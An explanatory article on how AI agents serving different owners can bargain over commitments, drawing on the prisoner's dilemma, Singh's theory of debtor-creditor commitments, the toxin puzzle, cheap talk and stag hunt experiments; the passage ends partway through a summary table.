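# Bargaining over commitments between AI agents

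## The cooperation problem that commitments are meant to solve

Bargaining over commitments is negotiation in which one agent takes on a duty towards another in exchange for a duty in return. Most of the work on it comes from multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how programs interact, and draws heavily on game theory and the philosophy of action. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and chooses its own steps towards it. When two such agents serve different people, each may need something that only the other can provide, but neither has a duty to provide it.

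Suppose that two small companies each run a software agent, A and B, that prepares a financial report overnight. Each agent could spend part of the night checking the other's figures and catch mistakes that the other tends to miss. Both companies would gain if both agents did this. But checking the other's report leaves each agent less time for its own, and each has to decide what to do before it learns what the other has done.

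Game theorists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means checking the other's report, while defecting means keeping the whole night for oneself and accepting whatever help arrives. The table shows each owner's payoff, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that owner. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
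| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents help, each owner gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, its owner gets 0 and the other agent's owner gets 5.

### Why both agents defect

A does not know whether B will cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A more in both cases, so A defects without needing to predict B's choice. B faces the same payoffs, so B defects too.

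An agent's action is a *best reply* to the other agent's action if it gives the agent its highest payoff against that action. Defecting is A's best reply whether B cooperates or defects. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, call this reasoning case analysis and point out that A need only assume that its own move has no effect on B's. A does not have to believe that B is rational.

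A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions from which neither agent gains by switching alone. The only one in the table is mutual defection, where an agent that switches alone falls from 1 to 0. If both agents cooperate, either could defect and go from 3 to 5. If only one cooperates, that agent could defect and go from 0 to 1.

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, because both owners go from 1 to 3. No other move from mutual defection qualifies, since if only one agent defects, the other agent's owner drops from 1 to 0. Once both agents are cooperating, no other outcome in the table is a Pareto improvement, because one owner can get 5 only if the other gets 0.

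When A and B negotiate, the *disagreement point* is what each gets if they reach no agreement. In this game it is 1 each, since without an agreement both defect. Neither agent will accept a deal that gives it less. B will not agree to help for nothing, for example, because B would get 0 instead of the 1 it can have by walking away. Mutual cooperation gives each agent two points more than the disagreement point, so a deal can gain them four points in total.

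Letting one agent go first does not solve the problem. Suppose A checks B's report in the evening and B is to return the favour after midnight. By then B already has A's help, so it gets 3 if it returns the favour and 5 if it defects, and it defects. A can foresee this, so it expects 0 if it helps and 1 if it doesn't, and it doesn't help. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem wherever one party contributes early and benefits later, as when someone pays a builder for a house that will take a year to finish. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

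Some cooperation problems can be solved by communication alone. Suppose the two reports need one shared data file, either agent can fetch it, and the only bad results are that both go or neither does. Rosenschein and Genesereth observe that a tiny amount of communication is enough here. The agents identify themselves and follow a common rule, for instance that the one whose name comes first in the alphabet takes the first job, and neither has a reason to depart from it. The prisoner's dilemma is harder because, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) stress in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, both players already know everything about the game and each still gains by defecting "irrespective of what the other player says or intends to do". They class this as a commitment problem, a failure to cooperate caused by the inability to make credible promises or threats. One remedy they name is for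 one player to commit to cooperating if and only if the other does.

Rosenschein and Genesereth had already analysed the case where promises bind. In their framework, each agent submits a list of outcomes it would accept, along with the move it will make if there is no deal. If the lists overlap, both agents must carry out an outcome from the overlap, and a fair arbiter picks one if there are several. On the payoffs above, A lists the outcome in which it alone defects, since asking for 5 does no harm. It leaves out the outcome in which it alone cooperates, because it can do better with no deal. B reasons the same way, so A's favourite outcome will not be on B's list. Adding mutual cooperation to its own list therefore cannot leave A worse off, and may get it 3 instead of 1. B adds it too, so both agents are bound to cooperate.

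The proof requires that both agents reason this way and that each knows the other does. It also assumes from the start that both are compelled to keep a deal once the lists have matched. The payoffs and the agents' selfishness are otherwise the same as before. How real agents could become bound in this way is a separate and difficult problem.

The table also describes only a single meeting. Agents that expect to deal with each other again have much less reason to defect, because they may lose the other's cooperation later if they defect now. This deterrent is weaker when an agent can disappear after one exchange or return under another name.

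### Three kinds of AI agent

Researchers have studied this problem for quite different kinds of machines, and what it takes for an agent to "intend" or "promise" something depends on which kind it is.

The oldest design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its programmers give it separate records for its beliefs (what it takes to be true), its desires (what it would like to bring about) and its intentions (the plans it has adopted). It repeatedly updates its beliefs from what it observes, considers which desires it could now pursue, adopts a plan, and carries out the next step. An adopted plan rules out conflicting plans. If A has adopted a plan to check B's report at midnight and a more profitable job comes up for the same hour, A must either keep the plan or replace it, following a rule its programmers wrote. Much of the formal theory uses BDI agents because their intentions can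 be read directly from their records.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives a number, the reward, after its actions. Training adjusts its policy (the rule that takes it from a situation to an action) so that it collects more reward over time. Many of these agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. When several agents learn together, that value depends on the others' strategies, because all their actions together determine the rewards. This is the case in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), which studies self-interested learners that propose joint plans and choose whether to bind themselves to them. A simple learner need not have anything like a plan or a promise inside it. Two such learners with no memory of earlier rounds, playing the game in the table above, will tend to drift into mutual defection,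 since defecting earns each of them more whatever the other does.

Agents built on language models are the most recent kind. A developer takes a model trained to continue text, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, and adds written instructions, some tools, and a loop in which the model reads what has happened and writes what to do next. Such an agent receives its goals and haggles in ordinary language. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then traded on the office's Slack channels without asking its owner for approval. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. This is good evidence that these agents can represent different owners. It is rather little evidence about how they behave when they could gain by cheating, because the participants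 were volunteers and colleagues, and the organisers had not set out to make the market adversarial.

It is also unclear how well such an agent knows the payoffs it is supposed to raise. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents chatted with employees in six offices for about five minutes each, then traded books on their behalf. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' rankings on 61% of pairs, while random guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they traded for. A payoff table lists the owner's actual payoffs, but a real agent will be working from an estimate of them.

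### Why nobody can just tell the agents to maximise the total

The payoffs in the table's four cells add up to 6, 5, 5 and 2. An agent that wanted the highest sum would always cooperate, since that raises the sum from 5 to 6 if the other agent cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. If one company owned both agents, it would tell them to maximize the sum, and the dilemma would disappear. Much early research on multiagent systems worked with agents roughly like this. Rosenschein and Genesereth complained that virtually everyone in the field assumed agents had identical or at least compatible goals, which they called the benevolent agent assumption. One of their counterexamples was an automated secretary that has to agree on a schedule with someone else's secretary while looking after its own owner's wishes.

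Telling agents to maximise the total payoff does not solve the problem when they have different owners. Suppose B's owner gives B that instruction, but A's owner tells A to maximise A's own payoff. B cooperates whatever A does, and A defects, so A's owner gets 5 and B's gets 0. If both owners tell their agents to maximise the total, they get 3 each, and if both choose the selfish instruction, they get 1 each. The owners' choice of instructions is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the agents' original one.

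In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein judge agreements first by Pareto optimality, which means that no agent could do better without another doing worse. They put this ahead of global optimality, which means that the sum of the benefits is as large as possible, because an agent that serves its own side will not in general take less just to raise the system's sum. Every globally optimal agreement is Pareto optimal, but the reverse does not hold, so they use the sum only to choose among agreements that are already Pareto optimal.

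Adding A's 3 to B's 3 also assumes that a point means the same to both owners, and Rosenschein and Genesereth warn that utility theory does not ordinarily permit such comparisons. If the payoffs are dollars, one can at least add the dollars. If the payoffs are a quiet weekend for one owner and a clean set of accounts for the other, it is hard to say what the agents would be maximising. The argument for defecting does not need a comparison between owners, because it compares each owner's payoffs only with that same owner's other payoffs.

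Owners also have ordinary reasons to want an agent that puts them first. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a person who hands an agent their banking credentials and would not want it to give the money to charity, however good the cause. Dafoe and colleagues describe the general situation as one with several principals (the people an agent acts for) whose preferences all count, unlike the usual task of making one machine do what its one user wants, where that user has priority. Agents may also have less practice with such situations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a request and getting back a result, but have trouble when the other agent is a long-lived peer with its own goals.

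Somebody who runs the whole marketplace has more options than either owner, and can rewrite the rules so that acting in one's own interest leads to a good result for everyone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein take this approach. One of their tests for a set of rules is stability, which means that no company should have an incentive to rebuild its agents with a different, more manipulative strategy. The instruction "everyone maximise the total" fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma, because either owner could gain two extra points by quietly changing it.

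### Obligations instead of goods

Most haggling is over things, as when one agent in Project Deal talked another down from $75 to $65 for an old folding bike. When agents bargain over commitments, they trade future conduct, and each takes on an obligation to the other. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, two cars in heavy traffic could strike such a bargain if one made room for the other on condition that the other kept moving and did not stay in its lane. Coding agents already attempt something like this. *SCARCE* (2026) describes agents that negotiate over private channels for a preferred position in a schedule, sometimes by offering to bid higher in a later round in return for flexibility now. Wyse and colleagues compare the two forms of trade in a board game where a player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. In the ordinary version, players swap chips,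 such as a red for a blue, and each gets its chip immediately. In the other version, each player promises to supply the chips for some of its partner's later steps, and neither receives anything yet. When the partner reaches the square, the other player may not provide the chip, either because it has run out or because it has decided to keep it.

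## How a commitment differs from an intention

Suppose agent B schedules a check of agent A's report for midnight, then deletes the entry at eleven. B's schedule looks the same whether B only intended to do the check or had committed to A to do it. If B only intended to do it, B has just changed its mind, but if B had committed to it, B has let A down and A has grounds for complaint.

### Plans that an agent holds on to

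An *intention* is an agent's own settled plan to do something. Much of the AI work on intentions starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Bratman argued that intentions play a role separate from beliefs and desires, and described them as partial plans that an agent is set on carrying out. Most philosophical theories had treated them as combinations of beliefs and desires. B may want A's owner to think well of it, and believe that a midnight check would help, without having decided to do one. Once B intends to do the check, it treats the question of whether to do it as settled for now.

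*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes what follows from having an intention in Bratman's sense. If B intends to check A's figures, it has to work out how to get access to them. It rejects plans that would make the check impossible, keeps track of whether the check succeeded, and tries again if it did not.

Keeping to a plan is useful because thinking takes time. Munindar Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives the example of someone who intends to be at the airport at six. If no taxi stops, she walks to a better spot, rents a car or asks a friend for a lift, but she does not keep reconsidering whether to be in a café at six instead. An agent that reconsiders its plans only occasionally will miss some opportunities, but if it thinks slowly and the world changes quickly, it should still do better on average.

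Singh and many others call an agent's persistence in its own plans "commitment", which has caused much confusion. Only the agent holds itself to the plan. *Persistent intention* is a clearer name, and it leaves *commitment* for an obligation that one agent owes to another.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, put persistent intentions into formal logic. They start from a persistent goal, which is roughly a goal that an agent may give up only for certain reasons. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, fit all of those reasons into one definition. Agent x has a persistent goal p, held for the reason q, if three things are true:

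- x believes that p is not yet true.
- x wants p to become true at some point.
- x goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

In symbols, with ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "from now on":

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ [GOAL(x, ◇p) until BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)]

An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. Suppose B intends to correct the figures in A's report. If a maintenance script happens to correct them and B doesn't notice, B has not carried out its intention. All three ways B can drop the goal depend on B's own beliefs. The definition doesn't require A's agreement, even though the report is A's.

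Singh objected that an agent built to this definition would be far too stubborn. Suppose Joe intends to go to Mars because he wants to enter the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, and then finds out what the training involves. The definition lets him drop the intention only if he has been to Mars, if going has become impossible, or if he no longer wants to be a pioneer. None of these is true, so he has to keep trying although he can no longer face it, which looks irrational.

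Letting Joe give up on the trip whenever its drawbacks outweigh its value to him reduces the rule to "an agent should intend something for as long as doing so is useful", which Singh calls a tautology. An agent that followed this rule would have to reconsider every plan from moment to moment, and intentions are meant to avoid that work. Adding Joe's dislike of training to his original reason doesn't help much either, because one would have to add every other possible drawback too.

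Singh proposes that an agent should decide how much effort a goal is worth when it adopts the intention. It reconsiders only when it has used well over that amount, or has run out of safe things to try that take little effort. B might allow twenty minutes for A's report. This is a sensible way for B to manage its evening, but B sets the budget, and when the twenty minutes are up, B may extend it or drop the plan without asking A.

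### An obligation with two ends

A *commitment* connects two agents, one of which is committed to the other, usually to do something or bring something about. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into multiagent research, argued for this in 1995 under the name "social commitment". *Social and individual commitment* (Cavedon, Rao and Tidhar, 1997) takes up his claim that agents working in teams rely on commitments that lie outside any one of them.

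In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh calls the agent that owes a commitment the *debtor* and the agent it is owed to the *creditor*. The debt need not be money, and the creditor need not be the one who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to the merchant's customer, the merchant is the creditor even though the customer gets the parcel. If a police constable commits to a district attorney to serve a citizen with a subpoena, the district attorney is the creditor, and the citizen hardly benefits.

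The usual notation has four places:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. An earlier version, in Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), had no separate place for the condition. It instead had a place for the context group, whose rules apply and which settles disputes between the debtor and creditor. For a sale on eBay, the context group is eBay. Singh later treated every commitment as conditional in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, so an unconditional commitment is one whose condition is already true.

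Suppose a seller's agent offers a buyer's agent a printer for $200. The offer creates this commitment:

C(seller, buyer, buyer pays $200, seller delivers printer)

Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, lists seven things that can happen to a commitment. The table applies them to the printer.

| Operation | Who brings it about | What happens in the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The seller makes the offer. |
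| Detach | Whoever makes the condition true | The buyer pays, so the seller now owes the printer outright. |
| Discharge | Debtor | The printer arrives. |
| Release | Creditor or context group | The buyer lets the seller off. |
| Cancel | Debtor | The seller withdraws. |
| Delegate | Old or new debtor, or context group | Another shop takes over the delivery. |
| Assign | Creditor or context group | The buyer passes its claim on to a sister company. |

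Singh's accounts differ slightly on who may delegate a commitment. His 1999 list gives this power to the new debtor and the context group, while his later essay gives it to the old debtor. In his later work, the old debtor also stays ultimately responsible, so if a seller delegates an order to another shop that never delivers, the buyer can still go back to the original seller.

A condition can be met in parts. If a pharmacy commits to deliver medicine to a customer who pays and shows a prescription, then once the customer has shown it, the pharmacy owes the medicine on payment alone. The debtor can also act before the condition is met. If the seller sends the printer before the buyer has paid, the seller has already discharged its commitment. The formula only describes what the seller owes, so it does not oblige the buyer to pay the $200. That duty would be a separate commitment, with the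 buyer as debtor.

Whether the buyer has paid matters most if the seller backs out. In the life cycle that *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses, the debtor (here the seller) merely terminates a commitment by cancelling it before its condition (here payment) comes true, but violates it by cancelling afterwards. A commitment can also expire because its condition can no longer come true, for example when the offer was good until Friday and the buyer has not paid by then.

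Castelfranchi and Singh disagree about how a commitment begins. Castelfranchi wants the creditor to accept it first, because he worries that an agent could otherwise "commit" to harming another and so present a threat as an obligation. Singh lets the debtor create a commitment just by declaring it. He points out that a customer can ignore a shop's offer for days and then pay, and the offer was valid all along. A creditor that doesn't want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor.

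Singh's rule seems better for describing a negotiation, because it gives a clear meaning to the period when an offer has been made but not answered. Castelfranchi's worry is reasonable, but requiring acceptance would not stop a malicious agent from doing the harm. Parties that need explicit acceptance can make it part of the condition. For example, the seller can commit to deliver tomorrow if the buyer commits today to pay on delivery.

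### Three tests

Intentions and commitments differ in who may end them. If B merely intends to check A's report, it may drop the intention as soon as the reason for it lapses, without telling anyone. If B has committed to A to check it, A can release B from the commitment. B can also cancel, and Singh insists that autonomous agents must be able to do so at will, but B must then answer for it under the rules of the context group. In his example, the context group is a marketplace, and a merchant cancels an order and refunds the customer. The marketplace may well excuse the merchant if a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but may penalise or expel it if it cancelled because it found someone who would pay more.

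The value of a commitment therefore depends on the rules for cancelling it. In an early version of his notation, Singh attached a clause to each commitment specifying when the debtor could cancel. Setting the clause to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and setting it to "true" let the debtor cancel at will. The commitment would then give A little more than information about B's current plans, even though B was formally A's debtor.

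An agent that breaks a commitment wrongs the creditor, the party to whom it was committed, whereas an agent that abandons an intention fails in no duty to anyone, even if it upsets its own later plans or disappoints others. People other than the creditor may also lose out when a commitment is broken, but the agent has not wronged them. If a shipper owes delivery to a merchant and loses the parcel, the customer goes without it, but the customer's complaint is against the merchant, assuming the merchant had promised delivery.

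A commitment can exist without the matching mental state, whereas an intention is itself a mental state. Singh describes an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a commitment to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding all of them. It need not be deceiving anyone, because it may sincerely expect at least 20 people not to turn up. In another of his examples, a trustworthy friend promises him a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up, because he either forgot or had an emergency. If the friend forgot, he had no intention of driving at the appointed hour, but he still broke his promise.

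This last test matters for AI agents because only one of the three kinds described earlier, the belief-desire-intention agent, stores its intentions where one can look them up. All three kinds can send a message that counts as an offer under a marketplace's rules. The other side can then judge whether the agent kept its commitment by comparing the message with what happened.

### Could shared beliefs do the same job?

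Some researchers have tried to derive obligations between agents from each agent's mental states. Cohen and Levesque began by letting one agent's intention depend on its beliefs about another agent's intention. Levesque and colleagues go further and hold that even a joint commitment, in which several agents take on a goal together, ultimately reduces to the participants' mental states.

Two agents *mutually believe* something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Agents with a joint goal keep it until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worth having. If one agent privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible, it must try to let the other know, and the other can rely on this. The need for mutual belief also explains why contracts usually name concrete deliverables, since a supplier must both do the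 work and show the customer that it is done.

Castelfranchi and Singh both deny that a commitment can be reduced to intentions and mutual beliefs, although Castelfranchi ties commitments more closely to the agents' beliefs and goals than Singh does. One of Singh's objections is that mutual belief is too fragile. When a seller promises a buyer a printer, mutual belief requires each to believe that the printer is coming, to believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. If the buyer begins to doubt even the hundredth level, the mutual belief is gone, but the seller still owes the buyer the printer.

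Agents generally can't create mutual belief by sending messages that may arrive late or not at all. The seller doesn't know that its offer has arrived until the buyer confirms it. The buyer then doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, and each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt. Singh complains that AI researchers quietly assume a single message is enough. Levesque and colleagues say explicitly that they assume, for simplicity, that the agents can always reach the right mutual belief eventually.

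Beliefs and intentions still matter because they explain why an agent takes on a commitment, and an agent that has adopted its commitment as a goal is more likely to keep it. Cavedon, Rao and Tidhar accordingly start from Castelfranchi's social commitments and formalise parts of the idea inside a belief-desire-intention system. An agent can keep a record of its commitments, but the commitments don't depend on that record. The record can be wrong, just as a shop's ledger can be wrong about who owes it money.

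Singh's account might also have to rely on beliefs to explain the conventions that give messages their meaning, since these conventions seem to exist because people share certain beliefs about them. For example, a broker who quotes a share price is usually just reporting the last trade, while a merchant who quotes a price is offering to sell. Such an offer might stand for 30 days between businesses, while an airline fare might stand for a minute. Singh analyses these conventions as further commitments, by which the members of a community accept the rule and agree to follow it. That keeps his account consistent but doesn't explain how a community could have got its first convention. Two agents that join an existing marketplace don't need that explanation, because the rules are already there.

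### Insincere promises, overheard plans and failed attempts

Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, just to stop her from taking up someone else's offer. Bianca doesn't intend to supply the camera, and Alessia suspects this, so they don't mutually believe that she will. Singh holds that Bianca is committed all the same and that Alessia can file a complaint. A defender of the reduction could reply that the complaint is based on the marketplace's rules about offers, and that Bianca was never committed in the psychological sense. That may be right about Bianca's psychology. But Alessia needs to know whether she has a claim to the camera, and even on that account, the answer doesn't depend on what Bianca had in mind.

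Suppose agent B writes in a shared log that it will check agent A's report at midnight. A reads this and cancels the check it had arranged elsewhere. B sees that A has read the log, and A sees that B has seen it. At eleven, B changes its mind. B sincerely intended to do the check and both agents knew it, so an account based on shared beliefs comes close to saying that B owed A the check. On Singh's account, an agent becomes bound only through its own communications, under the conventions that apply. If a log entry is just a note of B's plans, B owes A nothing and A took a risk. If the agents have a rule that log entries count as offers to whoever reads them, B has broken a commitment. A's reliance is the same in both cases, so reliance alone doesn't determine whether B made a commitment.

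The hardest case is a debtor that tries and fails. Munindar Singh judges a commitment by what happens in the world, so the friend who never came to drive him to the airport violated his commitment even if an emergency kept him away, though he would then have an excuse. This standard is awkward when success depends partly on luck. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, Durfee and Satinder Singh (2015) point out that an agent whose actions have uncertain results controls what it does but not how things turn out, so it should promise only a probability of success.

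In one example, a robot can open a gate to give a person a better route. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. Because no number of attempts guarantees an open gate, the robot can only promise that the gate will be open by a certain time with at least a certain probability. It keeps this commitment if it follows a policy that would achieve the promised probability in expectation.

Suppose the robot promises to open the gate with a probability of at least 0.95, and each try independently has a 0.7 chance of success. Two tries give 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, which is too low, but three give 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. The robot therefore keeps its commitment if it is prepared to try up to three times, even if every try fails, but breaks it if it plans to leave after one try, even if that try opens the gate.

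Probabilities like these help the creditor plan. Durfee and Singh compare a promise to finish an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95 and a promise to finish it within one minute with probability 0.5. The creditor can prepare to use the result if she receives the first promise, but with the second she does better to start the analysis herself in case the agent fails.

The definition also resolves a problem with older accounts, which let an agent give up a goal once it believes the goal is impossible. Durfee and Singh ask whether such an agent may take actions that risk making the goal impossible. In the gate example, a crowd may gather near the switch and give the robot a reason to leave. The older rule leaves unclear how much the robot may do to avoid the crowd. Under Durfee and Singh's definition, the robot may choose freely, but only among policies that still give the promised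 probability.

The drawback is that the creditor can't see the robot's policy. If the gate stays shut, she can't tell whether the robot tried three times and failed or left after one try. This brings back part of the problem that Munindar Singh wanted to avoid by judging commitments on public facts. Inspecting the robot's program would help, if its owner allows it, and so would a long record of its promises. Over twenty promises to succeed with probability 0.95, a robot that only just keeps its word should fail about once, while one that always leaves after a single try should fail about six times.

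## Why an intention alone gives little to bargain with

Suppose agent B asks agent A to check its report this evening, and says that it intends to check A's report after midnight. A has learned something about B's plans, but B owes A nothing. The main argument that A should not pay for this with its help has four premises:

1. In a bargain, each side gives something in return for what the other side gives.
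2. What B gives has to change what A can expect from B.
3. B may drop a bare intention once A has helped, and B then gains by dropping it.
4. A can foresee this when it decides whether to help.

The conclusion is that B's intention gives A nothing in return for its help.

The first premise distinguishes a bargain from a gift. The second rules out exchanges in which A gains nothing because B would behave the same way without the deal. The third holds in the report-checking game, where B does better by defecting once it has A's help. The fourth requires only that A can read the payoff table.

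An intention may give B something to bargain with. A gets 1 if it refuses to help. If it helps, it gets 3 when B sticks to its plan and 0 when B doesn't. Helping is therefore better for A on average if the probability that B sticks to its plan is above one third. Anyone defending intentions as a basis for bargaining has to show that having an intention can make B that likely to stick to its plan, and that A can tell whether B has one.

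### The price of an intention

An agent also can't bargain with something it is going to do anyway. Suppose B will check A's report for its own benefit, because B's figures draw on A's. A can easily believe that B intends to do the check, but has no reason to offer anything in return. B might threaten to skip the check unless A helps, but skipping it would hurt B, so A can ignore the threat. If the check were a burden to B, A would have a reason to offer something, but B would also have a reason to drop the plan once A had delivered. A might still offer something to find out when B will do the check, so that A can have the figures ready, but that exchange would be for information and wouldn't change what B does.

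A second difficulty is that one can't form an intention just to collect a reward for having it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed this in 1983 with a story retold in *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010). A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives tomorrow morning, and the person can keep it without drinking the toxin.

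By the afternoon, drinking can't affect the money, so the person will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. They already know this at midnight, so if they expect to act sensibly the next day, they can't sincerely intend to drink, however much they want the million. Kavka concluded that a person's reasons for an intention have to be reasons for doing the intended act, but the billionaire pays only for the intention.

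Kavka assumes the billionaire can read intentions perfectly. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) instead uses a lie detector that sometimes errs. He puts the accuracy of current methods at roughly 70 to 80%. He works out the expected payoff of each option, such as intending to drink and truthfully saying so, but finds the model's best option is irrational. A less accurate detector changes the chance of getting paid but doesn't give anyone a reason to drink the next afternoon.

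B is in much the same position if A offers to help on condition that B now intends to do the midnight check. B would like to have the intention because A's help is valuable, but it can see that it will have no reason to do the check at midnight. A commitment avoids this difficulty because B can create one by sending a message, which it can do for a reward. B's developer could write the check into B's plan record, but B will delete the entry if it reviews its plans at eleven with the same selfish goal, and A can foresee that too.

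### When talk about plans is believable

Economists call messages *cheap talk* if sending them uses up nothing of value and doesn't bind the sender. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be useful, because hearers act on what they hear and a misled hearer may do something that is bad for the speaker. In their example, Sally knows whether a demanding job or an easy one would suit her, but her employer doesn't. If she wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says.

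Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements about plans. A statement is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when it is true, and only then. It is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what she said. The second name is slightly misleading, because the statement doesn't oblige the speaker to do anything.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and there are three equally good restaurants in town. Susan says she is going to the second one. She wants Roberto to believe her if she is really going there, but not if she is going elsewhere. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. Roberto therefore has good reason to believe her, and her statement solves their problem.

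The same kind of statement fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. If A says "I will check your report", A wants B to believe it whether or not it is true, because B's help is useful either way. If B believes it and helps, A still does better by defecting. Believing A also gives B no reason to help, since B's best reply to cooperation is to defect.

Hearers can always ignore cheap talk completely, and speakers then have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible for people who share a language. They expect a hearer to start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want her to believe them.

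### Aumann's stag hunt

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an announced plan can be uninformative even if both parties want to coordinate. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his game, two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits, and it takes both of them to catch a stag. The payoff of one hunter, Artemis, comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
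|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither hunter randomizes: both hunt stag, or both hunt rabbits. Both hunters prefer the first, but hunting stag is risky. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits. Stag is better only if p is above 7/8.

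Now suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. The statement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by doing the same and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signaling. If Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope competes with her for rabbits. So whichever animal she plans to hunt, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, and has a reason to say that she will hunt stag herself. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

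If Artemis were sure that Calliope believed her, she would have no reason to deceive Calliope. If she had doubts, she might prefer to hunt rabbits, which is safer, but she would still announce that she would hunt stag in case it worked.

Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force, but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal. They compare the hunters to two firms that invite each other to cut output and share monopoly profits. Even a firm that plans to cheat wants the other to accept, so the invitation isn't self-signaling. Antitrust law still discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support the law.

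In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the disagreement with 252 participants in Barcelona. They played ten rounds for money with changing, anonymous partners. In most sessions, one member of each pair first marked a form that read "I intend to play" followed by a choice of two actions. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, one of which had Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. He also ran sessions without messages, sessions in which the sender chose an action before writing the message, and a prisoner's dilemma.

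| Game and order of events | Pairs in which both hunted stag or both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 2% |

Aumann's argument is logically sound, but it poorly predicted what these people did when the message came first. Calliope only needs the probability that Artemis is telling the truth to be above 7/8. In the version with Aumann's payoffs, senders who announced stag went on to hunt it 79 times out of 89, or 89%, just above the 87.5% that makes it worth believing them.

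Whether the speaker chose before or after sending a message mattered more than one would expect from the payoffs. Joseph Farrell had predicted this in 1988, arguing that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker has already chosen when she speaks. In the sessions where the choice came first, two of the six groups settled almost entirely on stag, two almost entirely on rabbits, and two stayed mixed. On the strictest statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those without messages. Schlag and Vida (2015) later developed a theory in which hearers believe messages whenever they can do so consistently. Their theory also distinguishes talk about future plans, which helps the hunters, from talk about past actions.

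Charness reports that messages had a weaker effect when Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send them in a similar game. Their participants announced stag 81% of the time but hunted it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Charness reran the game with their payoffs but let only one player send messages, and 84% of pairs hunted stag, so the payoffs don't explain the difference. The difference may come from having two messages to interpret, from sending them by computer, or from the participants themselves.

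Announcements can also conflict when both people make them. Farrell and Rabin consider a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If only one of them announces a plan, it passes both tests and the other should follow it. If they announce different plans at the same time, they are no closer to agreeing on where to go. The table summarizes these cases.

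| Situation | If believed, does the speaker want to do it? | Does the speaker want belief only if it is true? | Is a stated intention enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a restaurant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opera or prize fight | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one person speaks |
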